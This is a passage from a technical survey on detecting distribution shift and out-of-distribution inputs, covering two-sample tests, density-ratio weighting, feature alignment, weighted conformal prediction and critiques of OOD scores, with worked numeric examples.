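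In ProbeDrift, attention to the question had a PRR of only 0.27 even on in-distribution data, so the test settings don't explain the disagreement about this input. A likely cause is that Stacey and colleagues fitted the probe with one-step linear regression, which did badly in their own comparison of classifiers.

### Feature gaps

Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, also reduce the input to three numbers, and they report better transfer than an ordinary probe. Their method is for questions about a supplied passage. It starts from an imaginary ideal, the same model with a perfect prompt. If $h$ and $h^*$ are the last-layer hidden states of the real and ideal models, $P$ and $P^*$ their next-token distributions, and $W$ now stands for the matrix that turns hidden states into logits, then

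$$\mathrm{KL}(P^* \,\|\, P) \le 2\,\lVert W\rVert\,\lVert h^* - h\rVert$$

Nobody can compute $h^*$, so Bakman and colleagues assume that three features account for most of the gap: reliance on the passage, comprehension of it, and honesty. To find the honesty direction, they run the model on the same answer twice, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to lie, subtract the hidden states, and take the main direction of the differences over many examples. For comprehension, they compare the original passage with a version that has the right answer added. The final score is a weighted sum of the hidden state's projections onto the three directions. They use 256 labelled answers to choose the layers and fit the weights.

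The inequality motivates this score but doesn't justify it, because a large distance between hidden states need not mean a large difference in predictions. The choice of three features is also a guess. The method is a linear probe with three inputs, so it has little capacity to overfit to one dataset.

On in-distribution data with Llama-3.1-8B, its PRR was higher than an ordinary hidden-state probe's on questions about scientific papers (0.649 against 0.599), Wikipedia passages (0.666 against 0.530) and stories (0.597 against 0.473). With Mistral-7B, it did worse than the ordinary probe on stories (0.385 against 0.538). Bakman and colleagues attribute this to that model's limited capacity for long texts.

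For the transfer test, they trained on one of the three datasets and tested on another. The three-feature score held up better than the ordinary probe. This is a domain shift because the source changes while the task stays the same, but it is far milder than ProbeDrift's changes of task. The test also left out scores that need no training, which were the strongest alternatives in ProbeDrift. Perplexity, one of these scores, had a PRR of 0.579 on stories with Llama, so a transfer loss of 0.02 would cancel the three-feature score's advantage there. On Wikipedia passages, where perplexity had a PRR of 0.508, the three-feature score could lose much more and still beat it.

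## Measuring and correcting differences in samples and features

The scores in the previous sections are computed for one input at a time. A slight shift can be hard to see in a single text but obvious in a few hundred. Suppose a score follows a normal distribution on both film and book reviews, and averages 0.2 standard deviations higher on book reviews. As a detector of single book reviews, it has an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than chance. But the average over 500 book reviews will typically exceed the average over 500 film reviews by about three standard errors, which is strong evidence of a shift. Comparing whole samples shows whether the data have changed, though not which answers are wrong. Developers can use the comparison to correct an error estimate, a set of features or a confidence threshold.

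### Tests for a difference between two samples

A two-sample test assumes that both samples come from the same distribution. It then computes a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if that assumption is true. Developers conclude that the data have shifted if the p-value falls below a chosen level, often 5%.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs one number per text. It finds the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the two samples:

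$$Z = \max_t \,\bigl|F_{\text{train}}(t) - F_{\text{deploy}}(t)\bigr|$$

Here $F(t)$ is the share of a sample with a value of $t$ or less. If the film scores are 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.60, and the book scores are 0.30, 0.50, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, then four of the five film scores and none of the book scores are at or below $t = 0.25$, so $Z = 0.8$. With samples this small, chance alone produces a gap that large about 8% of the time, so the gap is not enough to conclude that there is a shift.

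For vectors, developers can run a separate test on each coordinate. More tests mean more chances of a false alarm, so the Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests. With 768 coordinates, the difference is significant only if at least one p-value is below 0.000065.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole vectors at once. It uses a kernel $k(x,x')$, a measure of similarity that is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

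$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

The first two terms are the average similarities within each sample, and the third uses the average similarity between the samples. If these averages are 0.60 for film reviews, 0.50 for book reviews and 0.45 between the two, the squared MMD is 0.60 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.20. When both samples come from the same distribution, the true value is zero. To get a p-value, developers pool the texts, repeatedly divide them into two groups at random, and count how often the random groups differ at least as much as the real ones.

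The third test uses a domain classifier, which predicts whether a text comes from the training data or from deployment. Developers train it on half of each sample and test it on the other half. Without a shift, its accuracy should be about 50%. An accuracy of 56% is only 1.2 standard errors above chance on 100 held-out texts, but 3.8 on 1,000.

### How many examples a test needs

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared these tests on two sets of small images, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the photographs of CIFAR-10. They simulated shifts by adding noise, rotating images, removing images of one class and so on. The table gives the share of shifts that each test detected at the 5% level, by the number of deployment images:

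| Test | Shifts | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov on class probabilities | All | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on features from an untrained network | All | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Domain classifier | All | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov on class probabilities | Small | 0% | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov on class probabilities | Medium | 14% | 38% | 66% | 76% |
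| Kolmogorov–Smirnov on class probabilities | Large | 32% | 82% | 96% | 100% |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected more than half of the large shifts with only 20 images, but needed 10,000 for small ones. With 1,000 images, it detected 84% of shifts that changed every image, but only 54% of those that changed one in ten. The domain classifier did badly on small samples because it must first be trained on half of the images.

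The best test in this comparison used the softmax probabilities of the ordinary label classifier, which a deployed model conveniently already produces. But an ideal classifier's probabilities don't respond to a pure background shift in text, so the test would miss one however large the sample. Rabanser and colleagues tested only images and left language to later work. A team worried about a change of topic should also test perplexities or pre-trained vectors.

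A shift can be statistically significant without reducing the model's accuracy. One of the tests found a difference even between MNIST's training and test images, because people had drawn the sixes slightly differently. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the examples that the domain classifier most confidently assigns to the new data, then checking the model's accuracy on them. A change of camera angle in a set of object photographs was easy to detect, but this check correctly indicated that the change did not reduce accuracy.

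### Importance weighting

If developers can assume covariate shift, they can estimate the error on new data without any new labels. Let $\ell(x,y)$ be the loss on one example, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Then

$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}_{\text{deploy}}[\ell] &= \sum_{x,y} p_{\text{deploy}}(x)\,p(y\mid x)\,\ell(x,y)\\ &= \sum_{x,y} p_{\text{train}}(x)\,p(y\mid x)\,\frac{p_{\text{deploy}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}\,\ell(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[w(x)\,\ell]\end{aligned}$$

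where $w(x)$ is the density ratio. The first line uses the assumption that $p(y\mid x)$ is the same in both places. The second multiplies and divides by $p_{\text{train}}(x)$, so every kind of input that occurs in deployment must also have some probability in training. Developers should use held-out labelled examples from the training distribution, because the error on the training examples themselves is too low.

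Suppose long texts are rarer in training than in deployment, and the classifier handles them badly:

| Length | Share of training | Share of deployment | Weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 90% | 50% | 0.56 | 2% |
| Long | 10% | 50% | 5 | 20% |

Without weights, the estimated error is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%. With them, it is 0.9 × 0.56 × 2% + 0.1 × 5 × 20% = 11%, which is the true error on a half-and-half mixture.

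The correction makes the estimate less precise, because half of the total weight now falls on a tenth of the examples. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\bigl(\sum_i w(x_i)\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2}$$

For 1,000 examples, 900 of them short, this gives 1,000² / (900 × 0.56² + 100 × 5²), or about 360. The rule does not account for which examples contain the errors. Here most errors are in the heavily weighted long texts, so the estimate's standard error is about 2.2 points, the same as that of an ordinary estimate from about 200 deployment texts.

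The weights correct only for the mix of inputs. If long texts in deployment are harder than those in training and have an error of 30%, the true error is 16%, but the weighted estimate is still 11%.

### Density ratios from a domain classifier

Few shifts are as simple as a change in length, so developers usually have to estimate the ratio. A domain classifier makes this possible. Let $\pi$ be the share of deployment texts in the pooled sample, and $\eta(x)$ the classifier's probability that text $x$ comes from deployment. By Bayes' rule, the odds $\eta/(1-\eta)$ equal $\pi\,p_{\text{deploy}}(x)$ divided by $(1-\pi)\,p_{\text{train}}(x)$. Rearranging gives the formula in *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026):

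$$w(x) = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{\eta(x)}{1-\eta(x)}$$

In the length example, the pooled data contain 1,000 training texts and 200 deployment texts, with 100 long texts from each source. An accurate domain classifier therefore gives a long text a 0.5 probability of coming from deployment, or odds of 1. Multiplying the odds by 1,000/200 gives the correct weight of 5.

The formula is very sensitive when the classifier is nearly certain. A probability of 0.99 means odds of 99, and 0.999 means odds of 999, so a change of less than one percentage point multiplies the weight by about ten. The domain classifier therefore has to be well calibrated at these extreme probabilities, where calibration is hardest to check.

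Large weights can also be correct. Wang and Goel (2026) show in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* that the density ratio can be very large even when the two distributions are close overall. To adapt their example to text, suppose that 95% of deployment texts follow the training distribution and the other 5% belong to a narrow kind that makes up one in 100,000 training texts. Each text of that kind has a weight of about 5,000. A labelled sample of 1,000 will probably contain none of these texts, but if it contains one, that text will have about five times the weight of all the others combined.

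Clipping the weights at a maximum makes the estimate steadier but biased. In the length example, a maximum of 3 raises the effective sample size from 360 to 543, but the estimated error after rescaling the weights is 8.75% instead of 11%. Wang and Goel apply the limit while estimating the ratio, which reduces overfitting. They also estimate how much weight the limit removes so they can compensate for it later.

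### Aligning the features

Instead of changing how much each text counts, developers can change the features so that the two datasets look alike. The simplest method matches their means and covariances. If $\mu_t$ and $\Sigma_t$ describe the training features and $\mu_d$ and $\Sigma_d$ the deployment features, each training vector $z$ becomes

$$z' = \mu_d + \Sigma_d^{1/2}\,\Sigma_t^{-1/2}\,(z - \mu_t)$$

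The factor $\Sigma_t^{-1/2}$ removes the spread and correlations of the training features, and $\Sigma_d^{1/2}$ adds those of the deployment features. If a single feature has mean 2 and standard deviation 1 on film reviews, and mean 5 and standard deviation 2 on book reviews, a film review with a value of 3 moves to 7. Developers then fit a new output layer to the moved film reviews and their labels.

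The method removes differences between the datasets even when they reflect real differences in the proportions of labels. Suppose a feature is +1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones on both sites, and that 50% of film reviews and 80% of book reviews are positive. The feature's mean is 0 on films and 0.6 on books, and its standard deviation is 1 on films and 0.8 on books. Alignment moves the film reviews from +1 and −1 to 1.4 and −0.2, so the boundary between the labels moves to 0.6. A bland book review at 0 now gets a negative label, although its probability of being positive is 0.8, as in the earlier example of label shift.

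Adversarial training goes beyond means and covariances. A feature extractor $G$ supplies features to two classifiers at once, a label classifier $C$ and a domain classifier $D$:

$$\min_{G,\,C}\;\max_{D}\;\bigl[L_{\text{label}}(C,G) - \lambda\,L_{\text{domain}}(D,G)\bigr]$$

The domain classifier learns to tell the two datasets apart, while the feature extractor learns to make the classifier's predictions worse. The label loss, computed only on the labelled training data, keeps the features useful for the task. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the label loss and the domain classifier's loss. If training succeeds, even the best domain classifier does no better than chance.

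### Why alignment can fail

Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, trace these methods to classic theory that links the loss of performance after a shift to how well a classifier can separate the two domains. The best-known result of this kind is a bound that Shai Ben-David and colleagues published in 2010. For any classifier $h$ in a given family,

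$$\varepsilon_{\text{deploy}}(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_{\text{train}}(h) + \tfrac12\,d + \varepsilon^*$$

$$d = 2\max_{h,h'}\bigl|P_{\text{train}}(h\neq h') - P_{\text{deploy}}(h\neq h')\bigr|, \qquad \varepsilon^* = \min_{h'}\bigl[\varepsilon_{\text{train}}(h')+\varepsilon_{\text{deploy}}(h')\bigr]$$

The distance $d$ measures how much the disagreement between two classifiers from the family can change from one dataset to the other. The last term, $\varepsilon^*$, is the lowest combined error that any single classifier in the family can reach.

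To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier with the lowest combined error. If $h$ is wrong on a deployment text, then either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree, so $\varepsilon_{\text{deploy}}(h) \le \varepsilon_{\text{deploy}}(h^*) + P_{\text{deploy}}(h\neq h^*)$. Their disagreement rates on deployment and training data differ by at most $d/2$. On training data, they can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most $\varepsilon_{\text{train}}(h) + \varepsilon_{\text{train}}(h^*)$. The training and deployment errors of $h^*$ sum to $\varepsilon^*$, which gives the bound.

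Adversarial training lowers the first two terms of the bound but doesn't control the third, $\varepsilon^*$, which depends on the features. Suppose half the reviews on each site are positive, and the feature extractor maps positive film reviews and negative book reviews to +1, and negative film reviews and positive book reviews to −1. The feature has the same distribution on both sites, so $d$ is zero. A classifier that labels +1 as positive gets every film review right and every book review wrong. The bound allows this outcome because $\varepsilon^*$ is 1 for these features. Calculating $\varepsilon^*$ requires labels from deployment, and a team without them would see only that the first two terms are zero.

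Perfect alignment can also make errors unavoidable. If the features have the same distribution on both sites, any classifier that uses them labels the same share of reviews positive on both. If the true shares are 50% and 80%, the classifier's error rates on the two sites must add up to at least 30%.

### Plain and weighted conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of labels instead of a single label, and adjusts the sets so that they contain the correct label at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The usual version, split conformal prediction, needs a trained classifier and $n$ labelled calibration texts that the classifier did not train on. Each calibration text's score is one minus the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. For an allowed failure rate of $\alpha$, the threshold is the score at position $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$ when the scores are sorted in increasing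 order. For a new text, the set includes every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

With 99 calibration texts and $\alpha = 0.1$, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that is 0.70, the set contains every label to which the classifier assigns a probability of at least 0.30. A review with a 95% probability of being positive gets only "positive", and one with a 60% probability gets both labels. The guarantee relies on exchangeability, which means the order of the calibration texts and the new text carries no information. The new text's score is then equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% probability of being among the lowest 90, however bad the classifier is.

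The guarantee applies only on average. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has memorised 90% of the cases in a population. It can reach 90% coverage by covering all of those cases and none of the rest.

Domain shift breaks exchangeability. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, restore the guarantee with density ratios. For a new text $x$, calibration text $i$ has the share

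$$p_i = \frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^n w(x_j) + w(x)}$$

and the new text's own share, $w(x)$ over the same total, goes to a score of infinity, because its true score is unknown. The threshold is the smallest score at which the shares up to that point add up to $1-\alpha$. In the length example, long texts make up 10% of the calibration set but have half the weight, so their higher scores raise the threshold.

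Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method by predicting the noise of aircraft wing sections from five measurements. With a target of 90% coverage, ordinary conformal prediction reached 90.2% without a shift and 82.2% after a simulated one. Weighting with the true ratio brought coverage back to 90.8%, and weighting with ratios from a domain classifier gave 91.0%. Coverage varied more between trials with weighting, by about as much as expected from the smaller effective sample size.

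### When the domain classifier is too good

These results come from a problem with five features and a shift designed to satisfy the covariate-shift assumption. Even there, a random forest used as the domain classifier assigned a probability of 1 to a point coming from the shifted data in about 2% of cases. This made the point's weight infinite, so Tibshirani and colleagues limited the probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

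Certainty is far more common with language-model features, because small differences add up over many dimensions. Suppose $m$ independent features each have a variance of 1, and the shift moves every mean by $\delta$. The average squared weight on training data is $e^{m\delta^2}$, so

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx n\,e^{-m\delta^2}$$

A shift of a tenth of a standard deviation in each dimension reduces the effective sample size of 1,000 examples to about 951 when there are five dimensions, and to about 21 when there are 384. Doubling the shift in 384 dimensions reduces it to less than one.

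When a domain classifier separates the datasets perfectly, calibration texts get weights near zero and new texts get very large ones. If a new text has more than a tenth of the total weight, the 90% threshold becomes infinite and the prediction set contains every label. The set is then certain to include the right label, but it doesn't help identify it. The separation may also be due to overfitting, because a linear classifier with 384 inputs can perfectly separate almost any two groups of up to 385 texts in total, even if all of them are film reviews. If the separation persists on held-out texts, the calibration set contains almost nothing like the new data, and reweighting can't fix that.

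### Current methods

Recent work deals with this by using fewer dimensions, limiting the weights or collecting labels. *Backward Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) trains the domain classifier on the label classifier's sorted class scores instead of the input, so a classifier with five labels needs a ratio in only five dimensions. The correction is exact if, for any given sorted scores, the chance that the label at each rank is correct is the same before and after the shift. A growing uncertainty gap violates that condition. If the classifier is right 96% of the time at a given confidence on film reviews and 85% at the same confidence on book reviews, reweighting film reviews by confidence cannot reveal the difference.

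*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) keeps the high-dimensional features but limits the new question's weight. The method represents each question by a vector of 384 numbers and estimates density ratios with a domain classifier. It then replaces the new question's weight with the largest weight in the calibration set, so a single extreme ratio can no longer make the prediction set include everything. They tested 16 language models on 272 pairs of subjects from the MMLU exam questions, calibrating on one subject and testing on the other with a 90% coverage target. For every model, ordinary conformal prediction fell well short of the target on some pairs, and for several models it fell short on more than half. The new method raised median coverage for all 16 models, with modestly larger sets, and helped most where coverage had been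 worst.

The method doesn't restore the full guarantee. Coverage can still fall short by an amount that depends on how differently the classifier's scores behave in the two subjects. Lin, Li and colleagues also expect the method to become more cautious when all the calibration weights are low. But with their default setting, multiplying every calibration weight by the same small number changes nothing, because the replacement weight shrinks too. So if the weights are low but equal, the method is the same as ordinary conformal prediction, even when the subjects have nothing in common.

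Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026), in *KMM-CP*, avoid the domain classifier. They choose weights that minimise the MMD between the weighted calibration set and the deployment set, subject to an upper limit on each weight. Their bound on the coverage error has one term for the remaining MMD and another proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}$, so closer matching helps only if it doesn't concentrate the weight on too few examples. A selective version also drops deployment inputs that the calibration set represents poorly. They tested both on molecules, using 64 features and taking the molecules farthest from the centre of each dataset as the shifted data. The table gives the average distance from the target coverage in percentage points:

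| Property predicted | No weights | Domain classifier | MMD weights | MMD weights, selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 40.9 | 7.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| Blocking of HIV | 18.5 | 29.7 | 8.7 | 1.3 |
| Entry into the brain | 42.4 | 39.6 | 31.9 | 21.3 |
| Causing mutations | 16.6 | 10.2 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Heart toxicity | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 0.9 |

Coverage on the HIV data was much worse with domain-classifier weights than with no weights. The selective figures are not directly comparable with the others because they exclude the half of the molecules that the calibration set represented worst.

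Coverage can also be good on average but too low for the one calibration set that a team has. In simulations for *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), weights very close to the true ones gave a median coverage of 90%, but between 45% and 57% of calibration sets gave coverage below the 90% target. A kernel estimate of the ratio in five dimensions had a largest weight of 36, when the true maximum was about 4. This error barely affected average coverage, since most of it lay in directions that didn't affect the scores, but it made a guarantee for a particular calibration set impossible. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) prove a related limit for systems that must answer a minimum share of questions at a limited error rate. Their method declined to certify a shift from Wikipedia questions to news questions.

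In some settings the ratio does not need to be estimated. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang et al., 2026) considers the shift that developers cause when they replace one model with another. The prompts stay the same and only the distribution of answers changes, so the ratio is the new model's probability of an answer divided by the old model's.

No ratio is needed when labels from the new domain are available, because ordinary split conformal prediction calibrated on them has its usual guarantee there, whatever the shift. Zhou and colleagues use half of a labeled sample from the new domain to train an "audit" model that predicts whether the old classifier is right, and the other half for calibration. The audit model makes the prediction sets larger where the old classifier is likely to fail.

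Reweighting inputs also cannot correct for a change in the model itself. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) ran eight small language models on the same exam questions but changed the temperature and the numerical precision of the weights between calibration and deployment. Mean coverage fell from 90.2% when the settings matched to 63.9% when they differed. The questions came from the same distribution, so the density ratio was 1 everywhere and a two-sample test on the questions would have had no shift to detect.

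### Domain-invariant features hide domain shift

Feature alignment makes domain shift harder to detect. If alignment succeeds completely, the features have the same distribution on film and book reviews, and so does any score computed from them. Such a score has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 for telling the two apart. Ordinary fine-tuning already removes some information about the domain, and adversarial training is designed to remove it. A team that wants both alignment and detection can use aligned features for its classifier and keep the pre-trained model alongside it for detection, as GNOME does.

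Error estimates need the same separation. Suppose adversarial training removes all information about length from the features, but the classifier still gets 2% of short texts and 20% of long texts wrong. A domain classifier that uses the aligned features can only give every text a weight of 1, so the estimated error stays at 3.8%. Weights computed from the original texts give the correct 11%.

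## What the scores miss, and the limits for language models

Confidence measures how clearly one of a classifier's labels beats the others, and distance measures how unusual the input's features are. Neither directly measures whether the input comes from a different distribution. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this mismatch causes errors that no better scoring formula can remove. In one of their examples, a classifier trained to tell cars from trucks receives a photograph of a dog. If the dog shares some of the features that the classifier uses to recognise trucks, the classifier may label it a truck with high confidence, because nothing in its training rewarded learning the features that distinguish dogs from vehicles.

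### How distance and confidence fail

A distance score can't work if the ID and OOD features look the same. Li and colleagues trained a small network to classify photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, and it reached 95% accuracy. When they tested it on photographs of dogs, the features overlapped almost completely with those of cats, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

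To see how common this is, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from the features of both ID and OOD images. No real detector has that advantage. The ID data were ImageNet-1K, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. On the harder OOD datasets, even the oracle could not clearly separate ID from OOD images. Li and colleagues call its remaining error irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a nonlinear classifier, or one that used earlier layers, might do better.

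Distance can also fail when the features differ, because hundreds of other directions can obscure the few useful ones. Li and colleagues raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average by keeping only a well-chosen set of directions. But they needed the OOD images to choose the directions, and the best ones for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others. Developers who don't know what shift to expect can't choose directions this way.

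Confidence is a poor way to detect OOD inputs when ID inputs are ambiguous or OOD inputs are unambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label fits and confidence is low. Confidence and similar scores separated these photographs from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The classifiers were also so confident about close-ups of striped textures that detecting these as OOD was no better than chance. Across 14 image models and three OOD datasets, maximum softmax probability (MSP) had an average FPR95 of 66.5%.

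Li and colleagues also tested BART, a language model, after fine-tuning it on the inference dataset MNLI, where its accuracy was 96.3%. With SNLI as the OOD data, four confidence-based scores had an FPR95 between 95.0% and 95.7%. This is no better than chance, because a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs would accept 95% of OOD inputs by chance. With QNLI, which is based on questions about Wikipedia passages, FPR95 is above 92% in the paper's text but 82.6% to 88.4% in its table.

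Accepting QNLI examples matters more than accepting SNLI examples. SNLI has the same three labels as MNLI, so accepting its examples is a failure only if the aim is to detect their source. QNLI is a different task, in which the model must judge whether a passage answers a question.

### Attempts to repair the scores

**Outlier exposure** gives the classifier OOD examples during training and teaches it to be unsure about them. With $K$ labels, the loss is

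$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\bigl[-\log p(y\mid x)\bigr] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\Bigl[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p(k\mid x')\Bigr]$$

The second term is lowest when every label gets the same probability. In Li and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, outlier exposure improved detection of most new-class datasets, but not handwritten digits. It also reduced accuracy on shifted images of the original classes by more than 10%. An example with reviews shows why. If developers use book reviews as outliers, training pushes the classifier towards 50% on "a beautiful book" and weakens its use of "beautiful" as evidence.

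Developers can instead add an extra class for everything unfamiliar. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network put bottles and cans, which resemble cups, in the extra class, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to the in-distribution classes.

**Epistemic uncertainty** might seem a better basis for detection, but Li and colleagues object that it shrinks as ID data accumulate, even though OOD inputs are as foreign as before. A one-weight version of Laplace-LoRA's formula shows the effect. With $\lambda = 1$ and a curvature of $c$ from each of $n$ training examples, the variance of the weight is

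$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{1+nc}$$

With $c = 0.01$, the variance is 0.5 after 100 examples and 0.0099 after 10,000. Versions of the model that disagreed with less data now agree, including on OOD inputs. In an experiment with a Bayesian output layer on fixed image features, detection got worse as the training set grew, until it was close to a single model's.

The objection is weaker in directions where the ID data don't vary, because $c = 0$ there and the variance never shrinks. A large fine-tuned model probably has more of these directions than the experiment's small output layer.

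A more accurate density model doesn't reliably help either. Suppose the ID data are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the OOD data have the same variance but mean 2. A density model with the correct mean ranks inputs farther from 0 as more OOD, which gives an AUROC of 0.855. A model whose mean is wrongly placed far below 0 ranks larger values as more OOD, which gives 0.921. If the OOD mean were −2 instead, the wrong model's AUROC would be 0.079. The best ranking depends on where the OOD data are, and a model of the ID data contains no information about that.

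Larger models improve detection but don't solve the problem. Li and colleagues compared twelve image models, the largest of which was a version of DINOv2 pre-trained on internet-scale data. On ImageNet-OOD, a dataset of new classes photographed in much the same way as ImageNet-1K, the oracle had an error above 5% with DINOv2's features, and the best practical score did much worse than the oracle. For MSP, FPR95 fell from 77.4% with a standard ResNet-50 to 56.2% with DINOv2.

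Pre-training on OOD data can make that data easier to detect, which matters for language models. Classifiers pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that supplied the ImageNet-OOD images, were much better at detecting ImageNet-OOD, though hardly more accurate on ImageNet-1K. Presumably they had learned features that describe the OOD images.

### Predicting errors instead of origins

The strongest reply to Li and colleagues is that users often don't care where an input came from. Someone who relies on a review classifier wants to know whether its answer is wrong, and the classifier's uncertainty about the label is close to the right measure for that. The ambiguous ImageNet photographs are then no longer a problem, because low confidence is appropriate when a grader might reject the chosen label.

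*ImageNet-OOD*, the paper that introduced the dataset, supports this reply. Its failure-detection test counts misclassified images of known classes as OOD, along with all images of new classes. The table gives AUROCs averaged over 13 networks. The known-class images are ordinary photographs in the first two columns and sketches in the third:

| Score | New-class detection | Failure detection | Failure detection, sketches |
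|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.798 | 0.869 | 0.768 |
| Top logit | 0.805 | 0.841 | 0.726 |
| Energy | 0.799 | 0.831 | 0.709 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.648 | 0.659 | 0.510 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.593 | 0.550 | 0.472 |

MSP, the simplest of the nine scores in the paper, was the best at failure detection in every comparison. The top logit was slightly better at finding new classes, but only because it gave misclassified photographs of known classes more normal scores, which is a disadvantage when looking for errors.

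The reply is strongest for domain shift, where a model can still give the right answer on an input from a new source. It is weak for new classes, because every answer the model can give is wrong. Accepting an image of a new class with high confidence therefore means missing an error, whichever aim the user has, so MSP's average FPR95 of 66.5% is still a serious failure. Domain shift can also cause confident errors, as when the AI-text detector classified most human texts as machine-written.

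The source of the inputs matters even to someone who only wants to predict errors, because a classifier's accuracy at a given confidence can change with the source. A change of source is a reason to measure that accuracy again.

### Whether to flag a harmless shift

Older image benchmarks gave high scores to detectors that responded to changes of style. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) trained a network on MNIST's handwritten digits and used notMNIST, a set of letters, as one of the OOD datasets. MSP had an AUROC of 0.888. When digits from two other sources were added to the ID side, so that a detector had to accept a 7 from a house number but reject a letter A, MSP's AUROC fell to 0.325. The paper's score, which subtracts an estimate of how unusual an image's style is, reached 0.967.

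They also tried a density model of style alone, using the averages and standard deviations of the network's first-layer features. It had an AUROC of 0.998 on the original benchmark, without the extra digits, so a detector could score almost perfectly there while using almost no information about which character an image showed.

The drop to 0.325 depends heavily on the added sources, which supplied about 78% of the ID images in the new test. The test also counts all of these images as ID, whether or not the network classifies them correctly. Networks trained on MNIST usually misclassify many house numbers, and a warning about a misclassified digit is useful.

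*ImageNet-OOD* makes a similar comparison with more realistic images. All nine scores rated sketches of known objects as more anomalous, on average, than ordinary photographs of unknown ones. The AUROC was 0.464 for MSP and 0.263 for the nearest-neighbour score. The scores also responded to style in networks with random weights, which have no training data for an image to differ from. They rated blurred photographs as more anomalous than clear ones and noisy photographs as less anomalous.

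Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* that no sharp line separates ID from OOD. They therefore used CLIP features to grade images on eight levels of semantic shift and eight levels of style shift. MSP's AUROC changed by an average of 5.6 points per level of semantic shift and 2.0 points per level of style shift. Greater style shift made new classes harder to detect. Style alone produced anomalous values for many scores only on a second dataset of generated images, which had drastic styles such as paper cut-outs.

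The two results are compatible. Long and colleagues studied how style affects the detection of images that all count as OOD, and style varied little in their main dataset. *ImageNet-OOD* compares a large change in style with a change in class.

Whether a detector should flag a harmless shift depends on what happens after the flag. If a person must read every flagted text, flagging harmless shifts wastes time, as when perplexity flagged Yelp reviews that the film classifier handled well. If developers respond to a run of flags by labeling a small sample, a false alarm wastes little effort, and the sample shows whether the shift is harmless. Li and colleagues also warn against looking for such a shift in a model's predictions, because a well-designed model's predictions stay the same when only the style changes.

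### A stated reference

A text can be OOD relative to a language model's fine-tuning data but familiar from its pre-training. *AP-OOD* gives the example of a cooking recipe passed to a news summariser. Shaheen and Mendelson note that training on broad web data blurs the boundary between ID and OOD, so the label OOD needs a stated reference dataset.

Pre-training data can't easily serve as that reference, because developers often don't disclose it and most distance scores need at least the average of the training vectors. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by replacing the average with the point where the logits of all tokens are as equal as possible, computed from the model's output layer. In a test on commonsense questions, using this point gave an AUROC of 0.661 for detecting wrong answers, compared with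 0.628 for an average estimated from the dataset's training questions.

When a model's training data are undisclosed, another option is to count a dataset as OOD if the base model can't solve it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used this criterion in *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning* to check their choice of datasets for Llama 2. This criterion makes difficulty part of the definition of OOD, so a detector may succeed by recognising hard questions rather than unfamiliar ones. For a fine-tuned model, the fine-tuning data are a clearer reference for what counts as OOD, and the team that fine-tuned it has them.

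### Many right answers to one question

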